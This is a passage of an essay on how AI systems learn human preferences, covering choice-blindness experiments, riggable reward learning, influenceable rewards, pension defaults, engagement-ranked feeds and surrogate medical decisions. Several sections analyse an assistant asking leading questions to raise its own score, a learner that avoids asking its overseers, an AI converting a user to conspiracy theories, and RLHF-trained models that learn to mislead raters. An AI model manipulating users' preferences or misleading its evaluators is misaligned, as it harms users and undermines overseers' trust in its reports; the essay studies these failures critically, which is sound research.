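People who noticed a swap returned to their original choice 82.5 per cent of the time. Someone with a strong preference is probably more likely both to notice the swap and to choose the same face again, so the false belief probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 82.5 and 43.8. The comparison between 93.3 and 56.6 is safer because it includes every trial and the swaps were made at random.

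For faces, the effect may not last. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2014 experiment by Taya and colleagues that found a change soon after the swap but none a week later. The paper's own experiments used political opinions. In the first, 140 people marked how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning Swedish schools to state control. The software then showed them four of their answers, after moving two to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm the answers, while the others also had to explain them.

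Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. (Pärnamets reports a similar figure, 58.4 per cent, from a survey of 118 people.) When they rated the proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for the false answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

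### Chen and Risen's objection

Psychologists have claimed since the 1950s that ordinary choices change preferences, even without trickery. In the usual free-choice experiment, someone rates a set of items, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates everything again. She tends to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Researchers have reported this effect in young children, people with amnesia and capuchin monkeys. If the psychologists are right, every choice is a mild fink, because it slightly changes the preference it tests.

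Chen and Risen objected that the same result would appear if nobody's preferences changed at all. Suppose a woman's settled liking for two paintings is 7 and 5, but her ratings are sometimes a point too high or too low. In the first round she gives both a 6, so the experimenter offers her a choice between them. She picks the one she likes better, which reveals her preference but doesn't change it. Her second ratings will average 7 and 5, so the gap between the paintings will seem to have grown from 0 to 2.

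Chen and Risen tested this in 2010 by having some people rate the paintings twice before choosing. A choice can't affect a rating that someone has already given, yet the ratings spread apart just as they did in the usual order. Decades of experiments therefore could not show whether choices change preferences.

One solution is to make people choose blind, so that the choice reveals nothing about what they like. Egan and colleagues did this with four-year-olds, and gave monkeys the illusion of choosing an item the experimenter had assigned. In their review, *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama call these designs elegant but say other flaws make the findings hard to interpret. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes a study by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan in which adults thought they were choosing between options shown too briefly to see, but the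 options were dummies. The adults later liked their supposed choices more, but only if they believed that they, not a computer, had made the choice. Sharot and others later found that a similar effect on ratings of holiday destinations lasted two to three years.

Another solution, which Risen and Chen suggested, is for the experimenter to control what people choose. The card trick comes close to this. Someone's first choice suggests that she likes that face better, so by Chen and Risen's reasoning her later ratings should favour it. After a swap, people's ratings instead shifted towards the face they had rejected, which selection can't explain.

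It is less clear why this happens. *The right face at the wrong place*, a 2023 study, mentions several possible explanations, including that people change their preferences to fit what they believe they chose, or that they repeat a supposed choice to be consistent. If the desire for consistency is responsible, an assistant that asks the same question five times and gets the same answer has much less than five times the evidence that one answer provides.

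### Created or disturbed?

People in these experiments may have had no ranking of the two faces until the experimenter asked for one. They would then be like the dead wire that becomes live when a conductor touches it, which philosophers call a finkish lack of a disposition. Or they may have had a ranking all along, which the trick disturbed. The difference matters because an assistant could try to recover the earlier preference only if there was one.

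Many psychologists believe that people construct preferences as they need them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises some of the evidence. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. Their preferences also depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options.

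In 2008 Simonson, who had helped to build this view, argued that it had gone too far. *The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008), a commentary on his paper, quotes his definition of inherent preferences as "stable preference components or dispositions" that a person has before any test. His example was a pillow he liked immediately in a shop. He objected that researchers design experiments to produce the largest possible effects and seldom check whether these persist or occur in ordinary shopping.

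Kivetz and colleagues largely agree, but they think the stable preferences are the more general ones. A child who has never eaten chocolate may already be disposed to like sweet things, and will show it by preferring chocolate to broccoli once she has tried both. A buyer may have a lasting desire for a fast computer and work out only in the shop how many processor cores that requires.

They also point out that some famous evidence that preferences are constructed depends on stable preferences. If a shop sells two cameras and adds a third that is clearly worse than the first, the first becomes more popular, but only among customers who already prefer it to the third.

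A formula that Tversky and Simonson proposed in 1993 allows for both kinds of preference:

V(x, S) = v(x) + w·g(x, S)

Here v(x) is the stable value of option x, g(x, S) is what the set of options S adds to it, and w is how much the context counts. If we extend "context" to include the card trick, the formula also applies to the faces. If the chosen face had a stable lead of 1.2 points, the swap contributed −1.0 and left a lead of 0.2. The full lead should then return as the effect of the swap wears off. If people had no stable ranking, v was the same for both faces, and the 1.2 and the 0.2 both came from what happened in the laboratory.

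The 93.3 per cent who repeated an ordinary choice may not reflect a stable ranking, because the first choice could have created the preference that people showed in the second. It would help to have ratings from before any choice and from a month later. By then, people whose existing preference was disturbed should favour the original face again, while those whose preference was created might become indifferent. Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is difficult to test which kind of preference produced a particular choice.

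Their compromise still seems a good guide for an assistant. The detergent buyer probably has a stable wish to avoid a rash, even if she forms her view of two new brands on the spot. The assistant can rely on that wish for longer than on her ranking of the brands.

### When the learner benefits from the answer

The experimenters had nothing to gain from a particular answer, but an AI system might. Suppose a travel assistant has to learn whether Omar wants a beach holiday or a hiking holiday. Its designers score it by how well the trip satisfies the preference it learned. Beach packages are easy to book, so it scores 1 if it learns that he wants the beach. Mountain huts fill up and guides cancel, so it scores only 0.2 if it learns that he wants to hike. A neutral question gives each answer a probability of 0.5, but "Shall I find you somewhere warm by the sea?" raises the probability of the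 beach answer to 0.9. Its expected score is

neutral question: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60

leading question: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

The leading question raises the assistant's score by 0.32, although the assistant books no better trip of either kind. Omar may even be worse off. Suppose he was equally likely to want either holiday beforehand, the leading question only moves people towards the beach, and a beach holiday is worth nothing to someone who wanted to hike. Judged by his original preference, the leading question is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.52 to him, compared with 0.60 for the neutral one. Training that rewards a high score could produce the leading question by trial and error, even if the assistant doesn't intend to deceive him.

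Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, would call this learning process riggable. They consider a learner that works out its reward function while also trying to maximise it. Let h be a complete history of its actions and observations, π its policy for choosing actions, and E(R | h) the average of the reward functions it would consider correct after h. The process is unriggable if

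Σ P(h | π) × E(R | h), summed over all histories h,

is the same for every policy. For the travel assistant, this is half beach and half hiking after a neutral question, but nine-tenths beach after the leading one.

A stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world that the learner's actions can reveal but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones still allow manipulation. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white and wants white to win, or plays as black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it will want its own side to lose. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the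 swap because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. They simulated this on a small grid, where money worth 10 to a banker lies one step north and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lies one step south. The father is one step away, the mother is two steps away, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. For comparison, they treated the mother's answer as correct and built a second learner whose goal is whatever she would say, whether or not it asks her.

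| What the parents would say | Kind of process | What the ordinary learner does | Score it expects | True score | Second learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Walks to the mother for an answer it could predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father because he is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
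| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The learner's behaviour in the second row is the most worrying. As long as it asks nobody, it treats banking and medicine as equally likely to be right, so it values the money at 5, half of the full 10. It can predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking them.

The second learner illustrates a general remedy. If an agent is told to pursue whatever goal a person will write down and put in an envelope in an hour, it could write the note itself. Forging the note achieves nothing if the agent's goal is instead what the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. In Omar's case, the goal could be to satisfy the preference he would have stated in answer to a neutral question.

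This remedy requires the designers to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Omar would presumably like to correct his assistant, but letting him do so gives it a reason to influence his corrections. The remedy also works best if he has a preference before anyone asks. If he doesn't, his answer to the neutral question is just what that particular wording would have produced.

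### Which Omar to satisfy

The leading question might make Omar really want the beach, rather than just say he does, and he might come home delighted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases. At each moment, the person is in a state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions and determines how she scores the AI's actions. Each action can change both the world and θ, so the designer must decide which θ to use for scoring.

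In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates the idea and scores it −100, but after one exposure he becomes a believer and scores each later one +100. If the objective scores each moment by his feelings at the time, converting him is the best policy over any period longer than two steps. In a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike life as a poet. The table gives the eight objectives they compare.

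| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI converts Bob because he will soon enjoy it. |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | The AI has even more freedom to influence him, since his earlier objections count for nothing. |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in his first preferences, and it makes Derek a miserable poet. |
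| Natural shifts reward | The one he would have had at each moment without the AI | The AI can't help him improve on those preferences, and Derek still becomes a poet. |
| Constrained real-time reward | His at each moment, if his preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Often the AI can do nothing at all. |
| Myopic reward | His now, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still choose clickbait, because it ignores the later loss of trust. |
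| Privileged reward | A single one that someone has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change the person. |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have, each of which must rate the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction | Inaction is often the only policy that passes. |

They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to the first objective. Chatbots are usually trained on human ratings, which resembles the second objective because people judge each response after reading it. This may reward flattery and hidden flaws. Changing how far ahead the system plans only partly helps. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation, but a longer one lets the system account for the trust it would lose through clickbait.

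Bob's case seems easy because most people think conspiracy theories are bad for him. Suppose instead that the AI is teaching a child to read, and she hates the first lesson but loves every later one. The numbers could be exactly the same as Bob's, yet most people would want the lessons to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designer knows all of a person's possible preferences and how each action would change them. The result is more troubling because every objective they tried has a serious flaw even with this knowledge.

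### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept the model but think ParetoUD is too timid to be useful, since doing nothing always satisfies it. They regard influence as unavoidable, and propose that an AI should improve people's wellbeing within five limits:

- It should not create too much conflict among a person's urges, goals, identity and values.
- The person should endorse the whole course of events when she looks back on it.
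- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- The factual beliefs behind her preferences should not become less accurate.
- When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

For a teaching system, the baseline might be what a human tutor would have done, rather than inaction. This avoids the paralysis of the constrained objective and would probably allow the reading lessons. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish what the AI does from how its designers let it present things, so Omar's leading question could be the fault of the AI or its designers.

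Some of the limits are weak by themselves. Once Bob is a believer, he may approve of his conversion, so the second limit wouldn't prevent it, though the limit on inaccurate beliefs probably would. The third limit has a gap like the one in the chess example. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the average preferences expected with the AI and those expected under the baseline. If Omar is equally likely to want the beach or the mountains, an AI that always reversed his preference would leave that average unchanged.

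Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch, without experiments. They haven't settled how to measure the conflict or the distance, how much of either to allow, or which baseline to use. They admit that a baseline of no intervention would be wrong for someone whose preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Other recent work, including a 2025 position paper by Shen and colleagues, studies how people and AI systems adapt to each other, but Kanwal and Tran find most of it descriptive. Designers now have a better list of what to measure than they had in 2024, but no tested way to measure it.

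### Questions nobody asks

Another way to avoid influencing Omar is not to ask him anything. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Stuart Armstrong proposes that an AI should estimate how a person would react to a single prompt, such as a friend's question or an email, without actually giving it. The prompt has to be short and the first of its kind in about a week, so that it would change the person as little as possible. The person needn't answer, as long as the prompt would make them compare the options in their mind. This is much more modest than estimating what people would want if they were wiser or better informed.

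Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, illustrates the advantage with a man pricing a small violin. If we could ask him at many different times and in many different words, each time as if for the first time, his prices would average about 5.5, but they would vary with the time of day and with whether the description included the word "handmade". In reality, an AI could ask him only once or twice before his attitude to the violin changed and spoiled the later answers. A commenter objected that people's opinions usually improve as they think, so the first answers may be the spoiled ones. That seems right if the man is working out what the violin would fetch, but less so if he is just trying to stay consistent with the first number he gave.

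Nobody actually asks Omar the question, so it can't change him. But it could change the imagined Omar who hears it. The method would then attribute to the real Omar a preference he doesn't have, just as the simple conditional analysis does with the shopper who ranked the detergents only when surveyed. Another commenter asked Armstrong whether his method reveals hidden preferences or forces people to choose, and he answered that it does a bit of both.

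Comparing Omar's predicted answers across prompts can help to show whether he already has a preference or would only form one when asked. If the AI predicts that he would pick the beach under 18 of 20 fair wordings, that is reasonable evidence that he already leans that way. If he would pick whichever holiday comes last in the question, he probably has no preference yet, and the AI shouldn't record the average of his answers as though it were one. Armstrong also thinks the pattern of contradictory answers is informative, though it won't always show which answer to trust.

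A person can also be wrong about his future tastes. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants apples today and expects to want them tomorrow, but will then want oranges. No single question today would reveal this, so he recommends assessing preferences over time. The AI never hears the answers, so it has to predict them from other evidence about the person, and the accuracy of those predictions limits how well the method works.

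### Telling a fink from ordinary learning

People also change their minds for good reasons. When Tony finds out that Vesuvio is open after all, he goes there, but he values each dinner as much as he did before. In the earlier calculation, ordinary learning changes p, his estimate of the probability that Vesuvio is open, while a fink changes u, the worth of a dinner to him. An observer can't see either number directly, but comparing people can help show which one changed.

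Suppose an assistant gives 200 people the same accurate facts about beach and hiking holidays, then asks half of them a question that leans towards the beach and the other half a question that leans towards the mountains. If 70 in each group choose the beach, the wording made no overall difference, and any change from what they wanted before probably came from the facts. If 90 choose it in one group and 50 in the other, the wording made a difference of 40 percentage points. The face experiments clearly show a change that didn't come from new facts, because people learned nothing new about the faces and their later choices still moved towards whichever card the experimenter had handed them.

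How long a change in preference lasts is a poor guide to whether it came from learning. The altered political opinions in Strandberg and colleagues' study lasted a week, and people forget things they have properly learned. It would be more useful to tell people what had happened and see whether they changed back. The study told participants about the altered answers only after the last measurement, so nobody knows how many would have changed back.

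A participant in the study by Strandberg and colleagues who argues for a policy she had opposed may think of a good reason for it. If that reason persuades her, she has learned something, even though a trick made her look for it. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 1954 study by Janis and King in which people who argued aloud for a made-up forecast came to believe it more than people who didn't. Researchers could ask another group to argue for the opposite of their own answers, knowing that it was an exercise. If this group's opinions shifted as much as those of the tricked participants, the arguing would explain the shift. If they shifted less, the tricked participants' false belief about their own answers must have contributed. That false belief probably has some effect by itself, because people who only confirmed the altered answers shifted too.

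A preference that began as a fink, created by the question meant to detect it, can still be worth satisfying. If Omar comes home from the beach and says he would like to go again, the assistant should book another trip. But his enthusiasm in August isn't evidence that he wanted to go in March, when the assistant asked its leading question, so the assistant's designers shouldn't treat that enthusiasm as a reason to ask the next customer the same way.

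## Choices that imitate preferences: default pensions and engagement feeds

The leading question may have made Omar want the beach. Suppose instead that his booking form had arrived with the beach box already ticked, and he signed it without noticing. The assistant would record the same answer, although what he wanted hadn't changed. The ticked box is a mimic, like the clerk who slipped unscented detergent into a shopper's bag. On a blank form next week, Omar will probably tick the beach if the question changed his mind, but he may well tick something else if he only overlooked a ticked box.

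### A pension plan with the box ticked

In April 1998 a large American health care and insurance company began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k) plan, a workplace pension that employees pay into from their salaries. Before then, new employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. Under the new system, the company put 3 per cent of their pay into a money market fund, a very cautious investment, but they could change the rate, change the fund or leave at any time. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared people who joined the company in the year before the change with those who joined in the year after. When each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months, 37 per cent of the earlier group and 86 per cent of the later group were in the plan.

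The financial terms were much the same for both groups. The company also abolished a one-year waiting period at the same time, but Madrian and Shea found that this had almost no effect on how many people joined.

In the later group, 61 per cent of employees were paying exactly 3 per cent into the money market fund and nothing else, compared with only about 1 per cent of earlier employees. An assistant that learned from the payroll records would have to infer that the company had suddenly begun hiring people with an unusually strong preference for cautious funds.

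The effect of pension defaults on saving fades. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, used data from over 100 American plans and found that the gains in saving were smaller after 36 months than after 12. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both. They estimated that these policies raise saving by 0.6 per cent of income in the long run, compared with 2.6 per cent when projecting from the first year alone. Employees who had to sign up gradually caught up, many people changed jobs, and people who left a firm cashed out 42 per cent of their pension balances.

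### Did they want to save?

Madrian and Shea thought that most people at the company, including the new employees, wanted to save, and that the earlier employees had put off joining because they first had to choose a rate and pick from nine funds. Under the old rules, employees were more likely to have joined the longer they had stayed. Under the new rules, about 15 per cent left the plan in their first month, and hardly anyone left later. If this is right, the earlier employees' behaviour was misleading, because many who wanted to save had procrastinated. But Madrian and Shea attribute the new employees' use of the 3 per cent rate and the money market fund largely to inertia and to employees taking the default as advice.

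An economist could go further and say that staying in the plan always reveals a preference, as long as we count the effort of leaving. Choukhmane estimates that people behave as if changing their contribution cost them about $250. The table applies this figure to four imaginary employees.

| What being in the plan is worth to her | If she starts outside | If she starts inside |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | Joins | Stays |
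| $100 | Remains outside | Stays |
| −$100 | Remains outside | Stays |
| −$400 | Remains outside | Leaves |

On this account, Madrian and Shea's figures imply that 37 per cent of employees valued the plan at more than $250 and 14 per cent would have paid more than $250 to be out of it. The other 49 per cent were in between and kept the company's default. That was a sensible choice given the effort involved, but an observer can't tell from it whether any one of them would rather save or spend.

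Beyond the price of a phone call, the $250 could include the mental effort of paying attention or working out what to do, as Choukhmane explained in a 2019 draft. Some people don't weigh this cost at all, because they don't know there is anything to decide. In *Opt-in or opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2026) found that automatically enrolling low-income employees in Germany's public pension raised participation by 23 percentage points, even though most people opted out. The effect was stronger among those who didn't know whether they were enrolled, and people who don't know they are in a pension scheme can't have judged that leaving isn't worth the trouble.

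Still, people don't accept every default. Laibson, Madrian, Choi and colleagues studied a plan with a default contribution rate of 12 per cent of income. After a year, only a quarter of employees were still at that rate, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. So staying at a default is some evidence that a person doesn't strongly object to it.

Keeping a default because it seems like good advice is different from keeping it to avoid the effort of changing it. If an employee saves 3 per cent because she thinks her employer has worked out what is best for her, she wants to save 3 per cent, given what she believes. She is like Tony, who went to Bella Napoli because he thought Vesuvio was shut. A learner would be wrong to treat her choice as an imitation of a preference, but it should predict that she will change the rate if she finds out that the company picked 3 per cent because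 other companies did.

### A blank form in Kabul

To tell a wish to save from inertia, an employer could require everyone to fill in a form with no box already ticked and no hint about which to choose. If the people who stayed in the plan wanted to save, most of them should choose it again. If inertia kept them there, their choices should be similar to those of people who were never enrolled.

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, by Carroll, Choi and colleagues, reports that initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher when new employees had to make an explicit choice than when they had to sign up on their own initiative. If the same had happened at Madrian and Shea's company, about 65 per cent would have joined. That would mean that, of the 49 in every 100 employees whose enrolment depended on the default, 28 wanted to save and 21 didn't. The figures come from different companies,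 so this is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that both sides are partly right.

*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports a better test, run with the Afghan mobile phone company Roshan, which gave 949 employees a savings account linked to their salaries. An open lottery decided whether each person's contribution started at 0 or 5 per cent, so nobody had reason to take the starting rate as advice. Employees could change it with a phone call, an email or a text message. After two months, those who started at 5 per cent were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving. Among employees whose savings the company didn't top up, about 48 per cent of those who started at 5 per cent were saving, compared with about 1 per cent of those who started at 0.

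After six months the company stopped topping up anyone's savings and required every employee to say whether to carry on. 45 per cent chose to save. Those who had started at 5 per cent were 10 points more likely to do so than the others, at about 50 per cent against 40, so most of the original gap disappeared along with the default. Only 28 per cent of the others had been saving earlier, when many of them could still get a top-up. Some had apparently wanted to save, or at least had nothing against it, and hadn't got round to it.

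The remaining 10 points are harder to interpret. The lottery made the two groups alike at the start, so the difference must come from the six months of saving, not from a preference that people already had. Employees may have learned how much they could comfortably put aside, or they may have got used to saving. Either way, the fact that they kept saving after Blumenstock and colleagues removed the default doesn't show that they had wanted to save all along.

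### Posts that people reply to

A social media feed can create a similar problem. Twitter's ranking in 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or stay on it for two minutes. If someone spends two minutes on a post that insults his party and then writes a furious reply, the ranking would treat him much like someone who enjoyed the post and wants more.

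*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. For each of 806 American users in February 2023, the researchers collected the ten posts that Twitter would have put at the top of the user's feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user how angry, sad, anxious or happy every post was, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

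Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people follow. The last question matters because this comparison alone can't show that the ranking exploits anyone. People might like their friends' angriest posts best and have no way to ask for them.

| Ranked posts compared with the most recent ones | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
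| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

People liked the ranked posts very slightly better overall but liked the political ones less. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks their feed. Engagement therefore seems to be a poor guide to what users say they want in political posts, though for other posts it looks more like a weak guide than a misleading one.

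What people say they want isn't a perfect standard either. Milli and colleagues reordered each user's feed to put the posts they said they wanted at the top. The reordered feed was less angry, partisan and hostile. But it became less partisan and hostile almost entirely by showing fewer posts from political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them already picked by Twitter's ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. The users in the study were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

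*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is a newer audit of which kinds of engagement mislead. The researchers asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to judge which values each post expressed. The values in posts from accounts that users followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' own, while the values that the ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15.

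Likes and reposts fitted people's values fairly well. Replies didn't, and among Democrats they went slightly the other way. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If all the other engagement were likes, replies would account for

6.8 × 27 / (6.8 × 27 + 93.2) ≈ 0.66

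or about two thirds of the total weight. This would explain a lot, though the study didn't test it by experiment, and its data on engagement came from only 149 people. If the explanation is right, a designer wouldn't need to give up on behaviour as evidence. It would help just to stop treating an argument as a compliment.

### Two systems and one feed

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan built a mathematical model of how users can engage more with a platform but get less value from it. The model uses psychology's distinction between System 1, which is fast and impulsive, and System 2, which is slow and reflective. If a post appeals to System 1, the user keeps scrolling without thinking. Otherwise, she considers whether the feed is still worth her time, and leaves if it isn't.

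Here is a simplified version. Each good post is worth 3 to the user on reflection, and every post costs her 1 in time. When the good posts run out, the rest are worth nothing to her, and she would like to stop. But at that point, and again after each worthless post, there is a probability p that she impulsively reads another one. On average she reads p/(1 − p) of these extra posts, so with n good posts

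value = 2n − p/(1 − p)

| Good posts | p | Posts read, on average | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 19 | 0 | 19 | 38 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 34 | −4 |

A platform that starts from the first row can almost double engagement by finding better posts or by making the feed harder to put down. If it counts only posts read, it can't distinguish the second row from the third, even if it wants to please her. In the last row, she would be better off never opening the app.

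The model gives a reason to look at other behaviour. A user in the last row might delete the app after a bad evening, which is probably a more considered decision than reading one more post. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender system that learns from when people return to a platform rather than from what they do there. But people can also open an app out of habit, so returning may also only imitate a preference.

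In a field experiment published in *Nature* in 2026 as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the effect of ranking directly by randomly assigning American X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving people to the ranked feed increased their engagement and shifted some of their political opinions to the right. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on their opinions, apparently because the ranking had already led them to follow new accounts, which they kept following. What people read after the ranking is switched off may therefore still partly result from it.

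### Answers that win approval

People who rate AI systems' answers may approve an answer because it persuades them, even though it isn't what they asked for. Wen and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were right, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for programming problems. The models were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

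Someone who asks for a program to sort her invoices has a specific preference, and her approval normally indicates that the program satisfies it. A researcher can check whether she was approving the program or the confident explanation that came with it by running the program on real invoices, showing her the result and asking again. If she withdraws her approval, her first rating reflected the explanation.

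### Taking away the suspected cause

The blank form and the run on real invoices both remove whatever might be producing the choice, change as little else as possible, and test whether the person still makes it. The same test for the styrofoam dish would be to hit it where the Hater can't hear.

Removing one influence on a choice can introduce another. In his 2019 draft, Choukhmane followed British workers who moved from an employer that enrolled people in a pension automatically to one that didn't. They were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new pension than colleagues who had never been automatically enrolled, though the margin of error runs from about 1 to 25 points. This doesn't show that they had never cared about saving, because the new employer left workers out unless they signed up, so inertia could have hidden a wish to save. They might also have cared about their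 pensions but felt they had saved enough for the moment.

A deeper difficulty is deciding which causes of a choice to remove, since nobody makes a choice without any. Lewis said that the styrofoam dish doesn't break by the direct and standard process that fragile things undergo. People can apply this test to dishes because they know roughly how fragile things break. To apply it to a choice, they need a prior view of how preferences normally lead to action. If the standard process is careful thought, then Tony, who has refused pepperoni out of habit, was only imitating someone who dislikes it. If habit is allowed, it is hard to see why twenty years of leaving a pension alone shouldn't count. Anger raises the same problem. A campaigner may reply furiously to her opponents because she thinks someone should, and a feed without their posts would take away something she values.

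Sungho Choi, by contrast, counts the dish near the Hater as disposed to break when struck. By the same reasoning, an employee can be disposed to save when her employer enrols her and disposed not to when it doesn't. A pension fund can forecast its income from these dispositions alone.

An assistant that fills in her forms does need more than those two statements about her, because it decides which of the two situations she will be in. Both statements are true, but they don't determine which box it should tick. It could ask her once, with no box ticked. If she says she doesn't mind, it might reasonably enrol her to get the employer's contribution, but it should record this as its own decision, not as something she wanted.

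## Predicting what an unconscious patient would choose

Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient what she wants. Suppose Ruth, who is 71 and has damaged lungs, arrives at a hospital with pneumonia. Her doctors must decide tonight whether to put her on a ventilator, a machine that would breathe for her through a tube in her windpipe, but she loses consciousness before anyone asks whether she wants one.

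In American intensive care units, at least 70 per cent of deaths follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but only about 5 per cent of patients can make that decision themselves, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. In many Western countries, doctors should follow the patient's written instructions if she left any. Otherwise they turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who should make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. If the surrogate knows too little about her wishes, the decision depends on what would be best for her.

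*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had been able to decide, and a moral claim that other people ought to act on the answer.

### How well relatives predict

Because an unconscious patient can't confirm a surrogate's prediction, researchers test surrogates with people who can still speak. They describe an imagined illness, ask each person whether they would want a certain treatment, and separately ask the surrogate to predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and talking about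 treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

Newer figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, found that surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. The evidence on whether discussing the patient's wishes helps is mixed. One study in the review found that surrogates predicted better if they had done so, but *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites further research in which it made little difference.

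These percentages can flatter the surrogates. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs considered a drug that dissolves blood clots. In 191 pairs both people said yes, and in one pair both said no, so the surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance if each group gave its answers in the same proportions:

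κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

Over the four scenarios in the study, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5 per cent of the time, but kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was never above 0.18. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further and describes surrogates in general as no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if chance means tossing a coin, which would be right half the time. A stranger who always named the most popular answer would be harder to beat.

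Surrogates may go wrong partly because they start from their own wishes. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partners' decisions. Participants predicted that their partners would choose much as they had chosen for themselves, which is accurate when both partners want the same thing.

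### How often patients change their answers

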